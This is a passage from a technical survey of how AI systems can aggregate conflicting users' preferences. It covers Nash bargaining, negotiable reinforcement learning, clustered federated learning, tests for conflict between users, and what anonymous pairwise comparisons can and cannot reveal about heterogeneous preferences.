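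In case B, suppose that without a deal the landlord removes the dial, which each user finds as bad as living with the other's ideal. Each then has a fallback utility of −0.36. The product of their gains is highest at 0.5, where each gains 0.27 and the product is about 0.073. If Ruth gets a private heater that raises her fallback to −0.09, she no longer gains from a deal at 0.5. The product now peaks at about 0.36 on the dial, where her utility is about −0.03 and Karim's is about −0.19. The peak moves because Ruth needs the agreement less, although neither user's tastes have changed.

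Nash's rule gives more to the person who was already better placed. That may be reasonable for predicting what free people would sign, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness. A designer who adopts the rule avoids choosing weights but has to choose a fallback, and that choice can matter just as much.

In case C, suppose each user's fallback is 0. If the dial must stay at one setting, the product is highest at 0.5, where each user gets about 0.011, barely more than the fallback. If the fallback were 0.05, no fixed setting would be acceptable to both. Zhao and colleagues note that theorists usually assume a convex set of possible utilities, meaning that the parties can also reach any average of two possible results. Fixed settings alone don't satisfy this assumption, but the users can satisfy it by tossing a coin or taking turns. Either method raises the product to about 0.25,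 roughly 2,000 times its value at the midpoint.

Zhao and colleagues use the Nash product to grade optimisation algorithms and leave the final choice of outcome to the parties. They consider problems in which each party has several objectives, such as planning a drone's route when regulators care about safety and an operator cares about cost. A solution that is Pareto optimal for every party, judged by that party's own objectives, is an obvious candidate for agreement.

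A solution that is Pareto optimal for both parties may not exist. In one of their examples, one party wants a point close to both (1, 1) and (3, 3), so its Pareto optimal solutions form the line segment between them. The other party's targets are (3, 1) and (5, 3), which give a parallel segment, so the two parties share no optimal solution. If one party's targets are instead (1, 1) and (5, 3) and the other's are (2, 3) and (4, 1), the segments cross at (3, 2), which is optimal for both.

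For cases with no crossing, Zhao and colleagues add a concession rate for each party, which limits how far an acceptable solution can depart from that party's own best solutions. The rate works much like the tolerance around each occupant's ideal temperature in *Humans-in-the-Building*. Their score penalises solutions outside the region that every party would accept. In tests with up to three parties, it gave better ratings to algorithms that covered this region well, while the usual averages could give a good rating to a set of solutions that served one party very well and another badly. The score was designed to do this, so the tests mainly confirm that it works as intended. Using it also requires a way to set the concession rates.

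### Letting weights shift with events

Failure to agree can also lead each party to build its own machine. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI system, and a couple buying a household robot. If the nations can't agree on how the shared system should behave, they may end up in an arms race. Critch therefore looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy looks better to both parties.

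When the parties have different beliefs, such a policy works as follows:

1. The users agree on starting weights.
2. After each observation, the machine multiplies each user's weight by the probability which that user had given to the observation.
3. It takes the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, using each user's own beliefs to calculate what that user expects.

In the cake example, Alice gave red a 90% chance and Bob gave it 10%. If their weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets it all. If Alice had given red 60% and Bob 40%, their weights would have become 0.3 and 0.2. Splitting the cake would then have scored 10 and giving it all to Alice 9, so they would have split it.

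The multiplication is the same as in Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis predicted the evidence better. Here it also gives more weight to the wishes of the user who predicted better. Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy follows this pattern for some pair of starting weights. The users have reason to accept it because each expects to predict better than the other, and so expects to gain. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) present the result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem and run a simple agent of this kind in a simple environment.

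The shifts can compound. Suppose Alice and Bob face a series of cakes and neither changes their odds. After ten red cakes, Alice's weight is about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times Bob's, and the robot effectively ignores him. Bob agreed to this because he expected the weight to shift towards him. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement depends on both sides upholding the contract after its bets have been settled, and Bob now has little reason to. Many people would also deny that his interests matter less because his predictions were worse.

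Pareto optimality is a weak requirement in another way, since a machine that serves only Alice can satisfy it. Critch acknowledges this and leaves open how to choose starting weights that make both users better off than they would be without a deal. He also assumes that the users know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him.

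### Several users steering one evolutionary search

All these rules assume that somebody can write down each user's utilities. In interactive evolution, a person judges the candidate solutions directly, which suits matters of taste. Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes (2006) extended the method to groups in *Conflict Resolution and a Framework for Collaborative Interactive Evolution*.

Each day their participants designed a fictional character with six physical and six psychological traits, choosing one of eight values for each. To avoid tiring people, the program collected these designs once and then evolved new characters for 100 generations without asking anything more. It scored the new characters with two templates:

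- The first template gave a character one point for every user who had asked for each of its traits, so it rewarded popular traits.
- The second gave points according to how many of each user's traits the character matched. Four to twelve matches earned one point each, but one, two or three matches earned 9, 8 or 6 points, so that no user would go entirely unheard.

The bonus in the second template rewards token concessions. Suppose two users have asked for completely different characters. Matching six traits from each earns 12 points, while matching eleven from one and a single trait from the other earns 20.

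The two best characters from each template went to a vote, along with one character made by averaging everyone's choices and one made from the most frequent choices. The winner joined a continuing story. Ten users took part in phase 1 for five days, and ten different users took part in phase 2 over seven days and could skip days.

| Method | Phase 1 votes | Phase 2 votes |
|---|---|---|
| First template (popular traits) | 18 (36%) | 13 (25%) |
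| Second template (something for every user) | 17 (34%) | 21 (42%) |
| Averaging and frequency combined | 15 (30%) | 17 (33%) |

Szumlanski and colleagues report that users preferred the evolved characters at least twice as much as the others. But four of the six characters in each vote were evolved, so random voting would also have given them about twice as many votes. The actual votes were 35 to 15 and 34 to 17. There is also no clear evidence that users preferred one template to another. Under random voting, the three methods would have split the votes at least as unevenly as in phase 2 about 39% of the time, and as in phase 1 about 87% of the time. Even these percentages assume that the votes were independent, although the same few people voted day after day.

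The researchers also secretly timed how long users looked at each character. In phase 2, users spent 9,423 seconds on characters from the first template and 6,762 on those from the second, even though the second received more votes.

Two users asked permission to contact each other and coordinate their designs. At most 75% of the traits they wanted reached the vote, and on average four other users had happened to ask for the same traits. Szumlanski and colleagues take this as a good sign, because cooperation brought some reward without letting the pair take over. But the overlap with other users' requests makes it hard to tell how much influence the pair had.

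*ArchEvolve* (Mesioye, Falade and Akinola, 2025), a system for designing software, keeps a separate evolving population for each software architect's preferences. Each member of that population is a possible preference model, a set of weights on qualities such as cost, security and speed. Another population contains 100 candidate designs, and a design's score is its utility to the least satisfied architect. The qualities run from 0 to 1 and each architect's weights add up to 1, so the utilities at least share a conventional scale.

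The architects occasionally rate a few designs from 1 to 5, and preference models that predict an architect's ratings well get higher scores. But Mesioye and colleagues also give a formula that rewards a preference model for assigning high utility to the best designs found so far. Used alone, that formula would put all the weight on whichever quality is already strongest in those designs, regardless of what the architect wanted. A neural network saves the architects time by learning to predict a single rating for the whole team, so the system pools their preferences there even though it has separate preference models for them.

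Over 30 runs on each of two simulated projects, ArchEvolve averaged 0.15 and 0.21 on a measure of the team's distance from consensus, compared with 0.32 and 0.45 for a standard evolutionary method that averaged the architects' weights. The measure is the average distance from the final designs to each architect's ideal design, which scores 1 on the quality that architect values most and 0 on the others.

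Those scores are impossible under that definition, unless Mesioye and colleagues rescaled the measure without saying so. In the first project the architects' ideals are about 1.41 apart, so any design's distances to two of them must add up to at least 1.41, and the average distance can't fall below 0.71. The experiment also used simulated architects whose preferences never changed, so it doesn't show whether a real team would be happier with the designs.

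## The case for testing before choosing

Pooling works well for users whose preferences are compatible but can badly fail users whose preferences conflict, so a designer might measure which kind a system has before choosing between pooling and competition. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) gives a practical reason to test first, which is that separating users who could have shared one model stops each of them from benefiting from the others' data.

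A system that already has an accurate utility function for each user can maximise the average or help the worst-off without first testing whether users' preferences conflict, because both rules pick the same outcome when users are allied. A test could still justify merging sparse data, but pooling helps most when there are too few data to detect a difference between users. Perhaps the better reason to test is to show people that they have a conflict, so that they can choose an aggregation rule openly instead of accepting a default.

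### Each user's slope at the pooled optimum

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many people's devices. A server sends out the current model, each device improves it using its own data, and the server averages the improvements. Sattler and colleagues call the devices *congruent* if some setting of the model's parameters minimises every device's prediction error at once, at least compared with nearby settings. In one of their examples of incongruence, half the users find people with glasses attractive and the other half don't, so no single model can predict everyone's judgements.

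Suppose there are two groups, whose average prediction errors are R₁(θ) and R₂(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Pooled training minimises

F(θ) = a₁R₁(θ) + a₂R₂(θ),

where a₁ and a₂ are the groups' shares of the data. When training settles at a point θ*, the gradient of F, which collects its slopes in every direction, is zero:

a₁∇R₁(θ*) + a₂∇R₂(θ*) = 0.

Training on the weighted sum a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ can stop at θ* because both groups' gradients are zero, and neither group would gain from a small change. Otherwise, ∇R₁(θ*) = −(a₂/a₁)∇R₂(θ*), so the groups would gain from changes in exactly opposite directions.

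Measured gradients are never exactly zero, so the designer sets two thresholds. The server splits the users only if both of these conditions hold:

- The average gradient is smaller than ε₁, so pooled training has nearly finished.
- The largest individual gradient is bigger than ε₂, so at least one user would still gain a good deal from a change.

To group the users, the server calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of users' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It then splits the users into two clusters so that the highest similarity between users in different clusters is as low as possible. Each cluster trains its own model, and the server repeats the test within each cluster.

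For example, suppose three people share a dial. Their ideal settings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. The pooled optimum is 0.4, where the slopes of their utilities are −0.6, −0.4 and +1. The server would group the first two people. Their own pooled optimum is 0.15, where their slopes are −0.1 and +0.1. Whether the server would split them too depends on ε₂.

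That threshold matters because, at the optimum of two users' pooled data, only the size of their measured gradients can separate a conflict from noise. The gradients have to cancel out there, so they point in opposite directions even if the users agree perfectly and their data differ only by chance. Sattler and colleagues prove that the split is correct if the sampling error is small enough compared with the true gradients, but the designer has to estimate that error.

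The server can also return to the pooled model if the separate ones turn out worse, because it has already trained the pooled model before it considers a split. Sattler and colleagues conclude that their method always does at least as well as pooling, which is true as long as the server can measure performance reliably.

The experiments used small image and text models. In one, a device held handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and another held 5 to 9. Their data differed but didn't conflict, and both devices' gradients shrank towards zero over 1,000 rounds of training. When two devices held similar digits with some labels swapped, the largest gradient stopped shrinking and even grew. In a test with 20 devices in four groups, 20 handwritten digits per device were enough to separate the groups correctly, compared with about 500 colour photographs per device.

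Splitting could also make predictions much more accurate. When four groups each labelled photographs according to a different scrambled code, the pooled model stalled at about 20% accuracy, and three splits raised this to nearly 60%. These conflicts were much cleaner than most disagreements between people, because everyone in a group followed exactly the same code.

In a further experiment, each device had news articles on one of four topics. Splitting the devices by topic reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from about 43 to below 36. But articles about sport don't contradict articles about business. As Sattler and colleagues acknowledge, devices can be incongruent because the model is too simple to fit all their data. A larger model might have predicted all four topics well, so large gradients in opposite directions don't prove that users want different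 things.

### Testing the model or testing the outcome

A designer who borrows this test for preferences can apply it to the preference model's parameters or to the outcome, and the two tests can give different results.

In case A, where the two share a favourite, Ruth picks 0.5 over 0.9 about 54% of the time and Karim about 83%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of choices from each predicts about 69% for both. A smaller utility gap would fit Ruth's choices better and a larger one would fit Karim's, so their gradients are equal and opposite, at about 0.15 per choice. With enough data, the server would therefore separate Ruth and Karim even though they want the same setting.

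Applying the test to the outcome corrects this. The system finds the setting that maximises the sum of the two utilities, then checks the slope of each person's utility there. The last column of this table shows how much utility each person loses at that setting compared with their own favourite.

| Case | Pooled optimum | Slopes there (Ruth, Karim) | Losses (Ruth, Karim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
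| B | 0.5 | −0.6, +0.6 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| C | near 0.2 | −0.0000009, +0.0000009 | about 0, about 1 |

The slopes give the right answer in cases A and B. In case C, Karim loses nearly everything, yet his slope is only about one millionth because his bell curve is almost flat so far from his ideal. A small turn of the dial barely affects him, so any realistic threshold would classify him and Ruth as allied.

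The test gets worse as the conflict grows. With bell curves of the same width as in case C, Karim's slope at the pooled optimum is about 0.37 when the two ideals are 0.3 apart, about 0.013 at 0.4, and practically zero at 0.6. Yes-or-no preferences cause the same problem, because an occupant who is equally uncomfortable at every temperature outside her range has a slope of zero at all of them.

Sattler and colleagues' original use is less prone to this problem, because the usual penalties for wrong predictions keep rising as the predictions get worse, whereas people's utilities can level off.

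The remedy is to find each user's own best outcome as well as the pooled one and add up the losses:

total loss = (max u₁ + max u₂ + … + max uₙ) − max(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

The last term is the highest value the sum reaches at any single outcome. The total loss is zero exactly when one outcome is best for everybody, which is the definition of allied users. It is 0 in case A, 0.18 in case B and about 1 in case C. Comparing utilities is safer than comparing the users' favourite outcomes. If Ruth likes every setting from 0.4 to 0.6 equally, an optimiser might return 0.45 as her favourite and 0.55 as Karim's, although 0.55 would suit them both.

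This test requires an extra search for each user and an accurate model of each user's preferences far from the pooled optimum, where there may be few comparisons to learn from. Because the optimiser searches for the highest point of each estimated function, random errors will usually produce some apparent loss even for allied users. The designer still needs a threshold and records of who made which choice.

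### Shared and opposed parts

Users can have a conflict and still have a lot in common. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate the two by splitting each person's utility into a shared part and an opposed part:

u₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + (u₁ − u₂)/2

u₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − (u₁ − u₂)/2

In case B, the shared part is −(x − 0.5)² − 0.09, which peaks at the midpoint. Ruth's opposed part is 0.3 − 0.6x and Karim's is 0.6x − 0.3, so turning the dial raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The shared part is level at its peak, so the slopes of −0.6 and +0.6 in the table come entirely from the opposed parts.

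However, the size of the opposed part is a poor measure of conflict because it depends on the scale of each person's utility. In case A, Ruth and Karim want the same setting, yet Ruth's opposed part is 4.5(x − 0.5)², almost as large in magnitude as the shared part, −5.5(x − 0.5)². Dividing Karim's utility by ten removes the opposed part. The split therefore requires utilities measured in a common unit, as Harsanyi's sum does.

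Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, measure payoffs in money and let players make binding agreements to pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total but $20 less for the vendor who moved.

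The *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value, settles what each should get:

1. The vendors choose the locations with the highest total, $680, and start with half each, or $340.
2. They imagine a contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Both would go to the beach, where the first vendor leads by $200.
3. The first vendor gets half of that lead on top of the equal share, and the second gives up the same amount. They end with $440 and $240.

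So the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

Kalai and Kalai show that several older theories of bargaining and arbitration give this same answer when players can pay each other. The answer is less attractive when one person controls the outcome. Suppose Ruth and Karim value case B in the same money, and Ruth controls the dial if they fail to agree. In the imagined contest she would turn it to 0, past her own ideal, because this costs her 0.04 and Karim 0.64. Her lead is 0.6, so Karim pays her half of that, 0.3, to set the dial at 0.5. He ends with −0.39, which is worse than the −0.36 he would have had if she had chosen her favourite setting.

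This is a deliberate feature of the theory. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) say their value reflects a player's ability to inflict losses on others, allowing for what "spoilers" lose by doing so. They extend the approach beyond two players by considering a contest between every possible group and everyone outside it. The published version, *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), notes that this value equals the coco value when there are two players. A designer can use the shared and opposed parts to see where a conflict lies without accepting this way of settling it.

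### Do the Pareto sets overlap?

When users haven't decided how to trade off their own aims, a system can still look for outcomes that are Pareto optimal for every party. An outcome is Pareto optimal for a party if no other outcome does better on one of that party's aims without doing worse on another. Sun, Xu and Luo (2025), in *Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms for Multi-party Multi-objective Optimization*, define the *common Pareto set* as the overlap of the parties' own Pareto sets. If each party has only one aim, its Pareto set is its favourite outcomes, so the sets overlap exactly when the parties are allied.

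When each user has several aims, an overlap between their Pareto sets is weaker evidence that they want the same thing. Suppose Ruth is most comfortable at 22°C and Karim at 25°C, both also want to save on heating, and the thermostat's lowest setting is 16°C. Ruth's Pareto set runs from 16°C to 22°C, since anything warmer costs more and makes her less comfortable. Karim's runs from 16°C to 25°C. The sets overlap from 16°C to 22°C, but if comfort matters most to both of them, they still want different temperatures.

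Sun and colleagues describe a common Pareto optimal solution as acceptable to everybody without further compromise, but 16°C could be such a solution for two people who would both rather pay for some heat. Finding no common solution is more informative. If each person always welcomes an improvement on one aim that doesn't worsen another, their favourite option must lie in their own Pareto set. When those sets have no option in common, no option can be everyone's favourite, whatever trade-offs the users eventually make.

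Merging everybody's aims into one list can hide a common solution. Sun and colleagues construct a problem using strings of ones and zeros. One party wants ones in the first half of the string and has conflicting aims for the second half. The other wants ones in the second half and has conflicting aims for the first. With eight digits there are 256 strings, of which 16 are Pareto optimal for each party, and only the string of eight ones is optimal for both. If an optimiser treats the four aims as belonging to one person, 31 strings are Pareto optimal, and the result doesn't show which of them is optimal for both parties.

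The obvious procedure is to find each party's Pareto set and compare them. Sun and colleagues prove that this works on their strings, but warn about problems too hard to solve exactly, including some kinds of route planning. For those, the system can only approximate each set, and the approximations may share no solution even though the true sets overlap, so the system could report a conflict that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues also leave aside problems with no common solution, which they say are frequent when parties conflict strongly.

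### How far apart are two reward functions?

Another idea is to measure the distance between two users' reward functions and pool them if it is small. Measures such as EPIC and STARC first remove differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as a constant added to every reward or a change of scale. When people choose once from a fixed list, a simple distance of this kind is

d = √((1 − ρ)/2),

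where ρ is the correlation between the two users' utilities across the options. The distance is 0 if the utilities match apart from a constant and a positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In case A it is 0, so it avoids the problem of scale that affects the opposed part.

But the distance depends on every option, while an optimiser picks only the best one. Suppose two committee members each score 100 cities from 1 to 100. If their scores differ only in the order of the top two, the distance between them is about 0.002, even though they are opposed because each wants a different city. If they are allied on a favourite but rank the other 99 in opposite orders, the distance is about 0.985.

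Swapping the top two cities does little harm, and a committee might sensibly ignore it. A small distance can also hide a serious conflict. Suppose Ruth and Karim score 10,000 possible outcomes and give identical scores to all but one, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ruth gives the last outcome 2 and Karim gives it −1. The correlation between their scores is still about 0.995 and the distance about 0.05. An optimiser that used Ruth's model for both would pick the outcome Karim likes least. A distance is useful for summarising how similar two people's tastes are, but to find out whether they can share an outcome, a designer should compare their losses at the outcomes the optimiser might choose.

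### Finding who disagrees, and about what

If a large group fails a test, the designer will want to know where the conflict is. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) looks for it between pairs of users, using sheaves, a mathematical tool for checking whether local pieces of information fit together. The method draws a line between two users if they have ranked some of the same options, and marks the line if they ranked those options in different orders.

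A group with no marked lines may still be unable to agree on a ranking. Suppose one user ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. No two of them have ranked the same pair, so no line is marked, but their preferences form a circle. Sargsyan therefore adds a second check that combines several users' rankings and searches for circles. With 12 options and five users, this check took about a millisecond, while trying every possible ranking would have taken an estimated 2.7 minutes.

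For users who need only one outcome, the method is too strict. In a simulation with 50 voters and eight options, it marked 174 of the 179 lines, so the marks were little help in deciding whom to separate. Even with three options, two people who rank them at random share a favourite a third of the time but agree on the whole order only a sixth of the time, so half of the pairs with the same favourite would get a mark. Sargsyan designed the method for merging partial rankings from sources such as search engines or reviewers, where any mismatch needs repair. He distinguishes this from a vote among people who may legitimately disagree.

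HodgeRank, an older method that Sargsyan uses for comparison, looks for inconsistencies between options instead. It combines everybody's comparisons, fits one score to each option, and calculates how far each pair departs from those scores. This can show a designer which options form a circle, but not which users are involved. It can also miss a conflict. If half the users rank three options A, B, C and the rest rank them in reverse, equal scores fit the combined comparisons perfectly.

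Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare a similarly divided population with a mixed one in which all six rankings are equally common. Every pair of options splits 50–50 in both populations, so combined results from two-way comparisons can't distinguish them, however many are collected. Asking people to pick a favourite from all three options can distinguish them, because each option gets a third of the votes in the mixed population, while in the divided one A and C get half each and B gets none.

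Several measures of disagreement need these three-way choices. One is the variance of an option's rank. Another is *divisiveness*, which takes each rival option in turn, separates the people who prefer the original option to that rival from those who don't, and measures how differently the two camps rate the original option overall. These are the results for one option among 15:

| How people rank the option | Variance of its rank | Divisiveness |
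|---|---|---|
| At random | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 49 | 14 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.3 | 14 |

Variance makes the population with a small, enthusiastic minority look more united than one that ranks at random. Divisiveness gives that minority as much weight as an even split, so it is the better measure for a designer who worries about outvoted groups, though it doesn't show how large those groups are.

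Two-way comparisons are enough if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along a known line, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Preferences over the settings of a dial are often like this. Suppose 30% of people prefer 0.2 to 0.5, and 60% prefer 0.5 to 0.8. Everyone in the 30% must also prefer 0.5 to 0.8, so among these three settings 0.2 is the favourite of 30%, 0.5 of another 30%, and 0.8 of the remaining 40%. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that two-way comparisons also suffice under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. But that model gives everybody the same underlying strengths for the options, so a designer who used it to look for opposed camps would already be assuming there are none.

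Otherwise the system has to ask people for more information. Ouaguenouni and colleagues suggest short chains of questions, in which a user compares two options and then compares the winner with a third. By their formula, about 230,000 people would each have to answer two questions to estimate every three-way split among ten options to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. An online platform might reach that many people, but a household or committee would do better to ask each member for a full ranking. The formula assumes that people answer truthfully and without error.

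A designer may be able to choose from the nature of the task, without measuring disagreement. *Interactive Genetic Algorithm Based on Collective Decision Making with Multi-user Collaboration* (Guo, Wen and Hao, 2018) uses "common" collaboration, which draws on everybody's preferences, when the target is fixed and has clear features. When the goal is a matter of individual taste, it uses "personalised" collaboration, which centres on the current user and people with similar tastes. The distinction resembles Coyne's between asking annotators about a fact and letting them speak for themselves.

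Guo and colleagues tested their method with 20 students choosing wallpaper from about 17 billion combinations of style, colour and pattern. One task was to reach a specified design, and another was to find something "elegant". The program used the students' ratings and how long they looked at each design to estimate how similar two students were. On the "elegant" task, the method scored 0.17 on a calculated measure of dissatisfaction, compared with 0.26 and 0.32 for two earlier methods, and took 392 seconds rather than 492 and 533. The comparison covered the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the choice between common and personalised collaboration contributed. The students also didn't have to agree on a shared design.

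The rule for choosing similar users would cause trouble in a test for alliance, because a group in almost complete agreement could appear to contain no two people with similar tastes. Two students count as similar if their similarity score is at least 20% above the group's average. The score can't exceed 1, so if the average rises above about 0.83, no pair can qualify.

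## Whether comparison data can show that users disagree

The tests for conflict described so far need a record of what each user wants, which anonymous data don't contain. Suppose an anonymous dataset holds a million choices between options a and b, and each option wins half of them. Every user could be indifferent and picking at random, or half the users could prefer a by 3 points of utility while the other half prefer b by 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first camp picks a 95% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, so a wins half overall. Pooling does the indifferent users no harm, but the two camps are opposed if a and b are the only options. Another million anonymous comparisons wouldn't help a designer tell the two populations apart.

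### What anonymous choices can't reveal

Anonymous comparisons can be inadequate even for a designer who only wants to maximise average utility and doesn't care who disagrees. Shirali and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.1 that no method using such comparisons can guarantee a ranking of options by average utility that is more reliable than guesswork, whatever sample size the designer fixes in advance. The result applies when there are at least two options and two types of user, and the chance of picking an option changes continuously with its utility.

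One of their proofs, inspired by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, starts with two populations that produce the same data. In one, everybody picks a over b two-thirds of the time, which means a utility gap of 0.69. In the other, half the users pick a 97% of the time (a gap of 3.37) and half pick it 37% of the time (a gap of −0.55). Option a again wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but the average gap is 1.41. The strength of the keenest users' preference hardly shows in the data, because someone who already picks a 97% of the time can hardly pick it more often.

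This can also lead to a wrong ranking. Suppose we add to the population with the average gap of 1.41 an equal number of users who pick b two-thirds of the time. Option a now wins exactly half the comparisons, but the average gap still favours it by 0.36. Swapping the names of the options gives a population whose data are also split 50–50 but whose average gap favours b by 0.36.

Another proof combines a few users who have strong preferences with many who are indifferent. If every user prefers a to b by 1 point, a wins 73% of the time. If instead 1 user in 100 prefers a by 100 points and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 50.5% of the time. If 1 user in 10,000 prefers a by 10,000 points, a wins 50.005% of the time, and if that user preferred b by as much, a would win 49.995%. For any sample size, some factor is large enough to make these two cases too close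 to tell apart reliably. Few real populations contain people whose preferences are 10,000 times as strong as those in the first example, so the proof shows that this problem is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average penalty over the data, can't reliably measure the variance of users' utility gaps from anonymous data. That variance is 0 for the indifferent users in the opening example and 9 for the two camps.

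Anonymous data can sometimes show that users aren't all alike. Suppose half the users prefer a to b by 3 points and b to c by 3 points, and the rest are indifferent between all three. Option a beats b 73% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched those figures would predict that a beats c 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 75%. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the mismatch means that their preferences differ. These users' preferences don't conflict, though, since a is the favourite of half of them and as good as anything else for the others.

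### Getting more information from each user

A little more information can separate the indifferent users from the two camps. This table includes a third option, *c*. One camp puts *a* 3 points above *b* and *b* 3 points above *c*, while the other puts *c* 3 points above *b* and *b* 3 points above *a*.

| What the system records | Indifferent users | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Users pick a over b | 50% | 50% |
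| A user gives the same answer twice | 50% | 91% |
| A user ranks the options a, b, c or c, b, a | 33% | 91% |
| Average decision time, relative to indifferent users | 1 | 0.6 |

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person. The data need not include literal repeats, because a model can learn from pairs of different comparisons how one person's answers go together, and then predict what would happen if that person faced the same comparison twice. The variance in users' chances of picking a is

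P(a user picks a both times) − P(a user picks a once)².

This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the indifferent users and about 0.455 − 0.25 = 0.205 for the two camps. The method converts it into a variance in utility by dividing by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is 1/16 at a 50–50 split. For the two camps this gives about 3.3, but the true variance is 9. The conversion treats the curve as a straight line, so the method detects the conflict but understates it when people feel strongly.

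If every type of user judges every pair, a designer can recover the average without this approximation. Suppose Ruth prefers a by 3 points and Karim prefers b by 1. Both pick a about 25.6% of the time, and both pick b about 3.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 2, the sum of their utility gaps (3 − 1). This calculation ignores the 71% of rounds in which they disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a language model directly on such comparisons can find the right average with unlimited data only if it discards the disagreements. Fitting a reward model for each type and then averaging the models avoids discarding them, but requires more training and storage.

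They also tested reward models on three simulated types of user: one preferred long texts, one short and one medium-length. Despite the impossibility proof, a model trained on anonymous choices did fairly well, agreeing with the true average in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on unanimous choices.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times each user would have to repeat the same comparison on the same task before chatbots can be ranked by average utility. Each user's utilities run from 0 to 1. A simple method estimates each user's utility gap between two chatbots, limits the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averages the results across users. This method is biased because the estimate for a user whose true gap is 1 can be too low but never too high. If the closest two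 chatbots differ by Δ in average utility, the method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats from each user.

One of their better methods gives a chatbot that wins W of d repeats a score proportional to

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0.

For a user with a true gap of 1 and the standard Bradley–Terry curve, this score averages 0.69 with two repeats, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. Because the bias shrinks quickly, the number of repeats needs to grow only with log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate. Another of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random. The average number is constant, but a few users must still answer many times.

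These results assume that the designer knows how noisy users' choices are, and that a user who repeats a comparison answers independently each time. Someone who remembers her first answer and sticks to it will look much more certain than she is, and a group of indifferent users who do this will look like two opposed camps. It is also hard to get enough answers from each user. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each.

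Ranking three options at once is another way to link one person's choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that two-way comparisons can't identify users' hidden preferences if each user answers a limited number, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more answers can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. This is compatible with Aiyer and Shao's result, since ranking a few averages takes less information than recovering the whole spread of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues also sort annotators into types, train a language model for each type, and combine the models to minimise the largest regret, meaning a type's shortfall from what would suit it best. Rankings take more work from users, who must read and rank at least three chatbot answers instead of two.

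In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate users' average preference from only one choice per anonymous user and the time it took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options accumulates erratically until it reaches a threshold for one of them. People with stronger preferences tend to reach a threshold sooner, so the two camps in the table decide faster than the indifferent users. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate converges on the true average preference. On simulated and real data, it was also more accurate than methods that used choices alone, whose errors stopped shrinking even when more data was added.

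A system can record response times with almost no extra effort, but the method depends on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. If Karim reads more slowly than Ruth, or deliberates longer over everything, his preferences may look weaker than they are. This is a bigger concern when users compare two long chatbot answers than when they compare the names of two cities.

### Replacing information with an assumption

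In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use only anonymous two-way choices. Instead of using extra information, they assume that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user who likes an option more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Users then choose the option with the higher average utility in more than half of the comparisons between two options. Standard training fits the percentage of users who pick each option, while the sign estimator finds the utility function whose ordering agrees with the most choices. With unlimited data, it recovers the order of the options by average utility, but not the size of the gaps between them.

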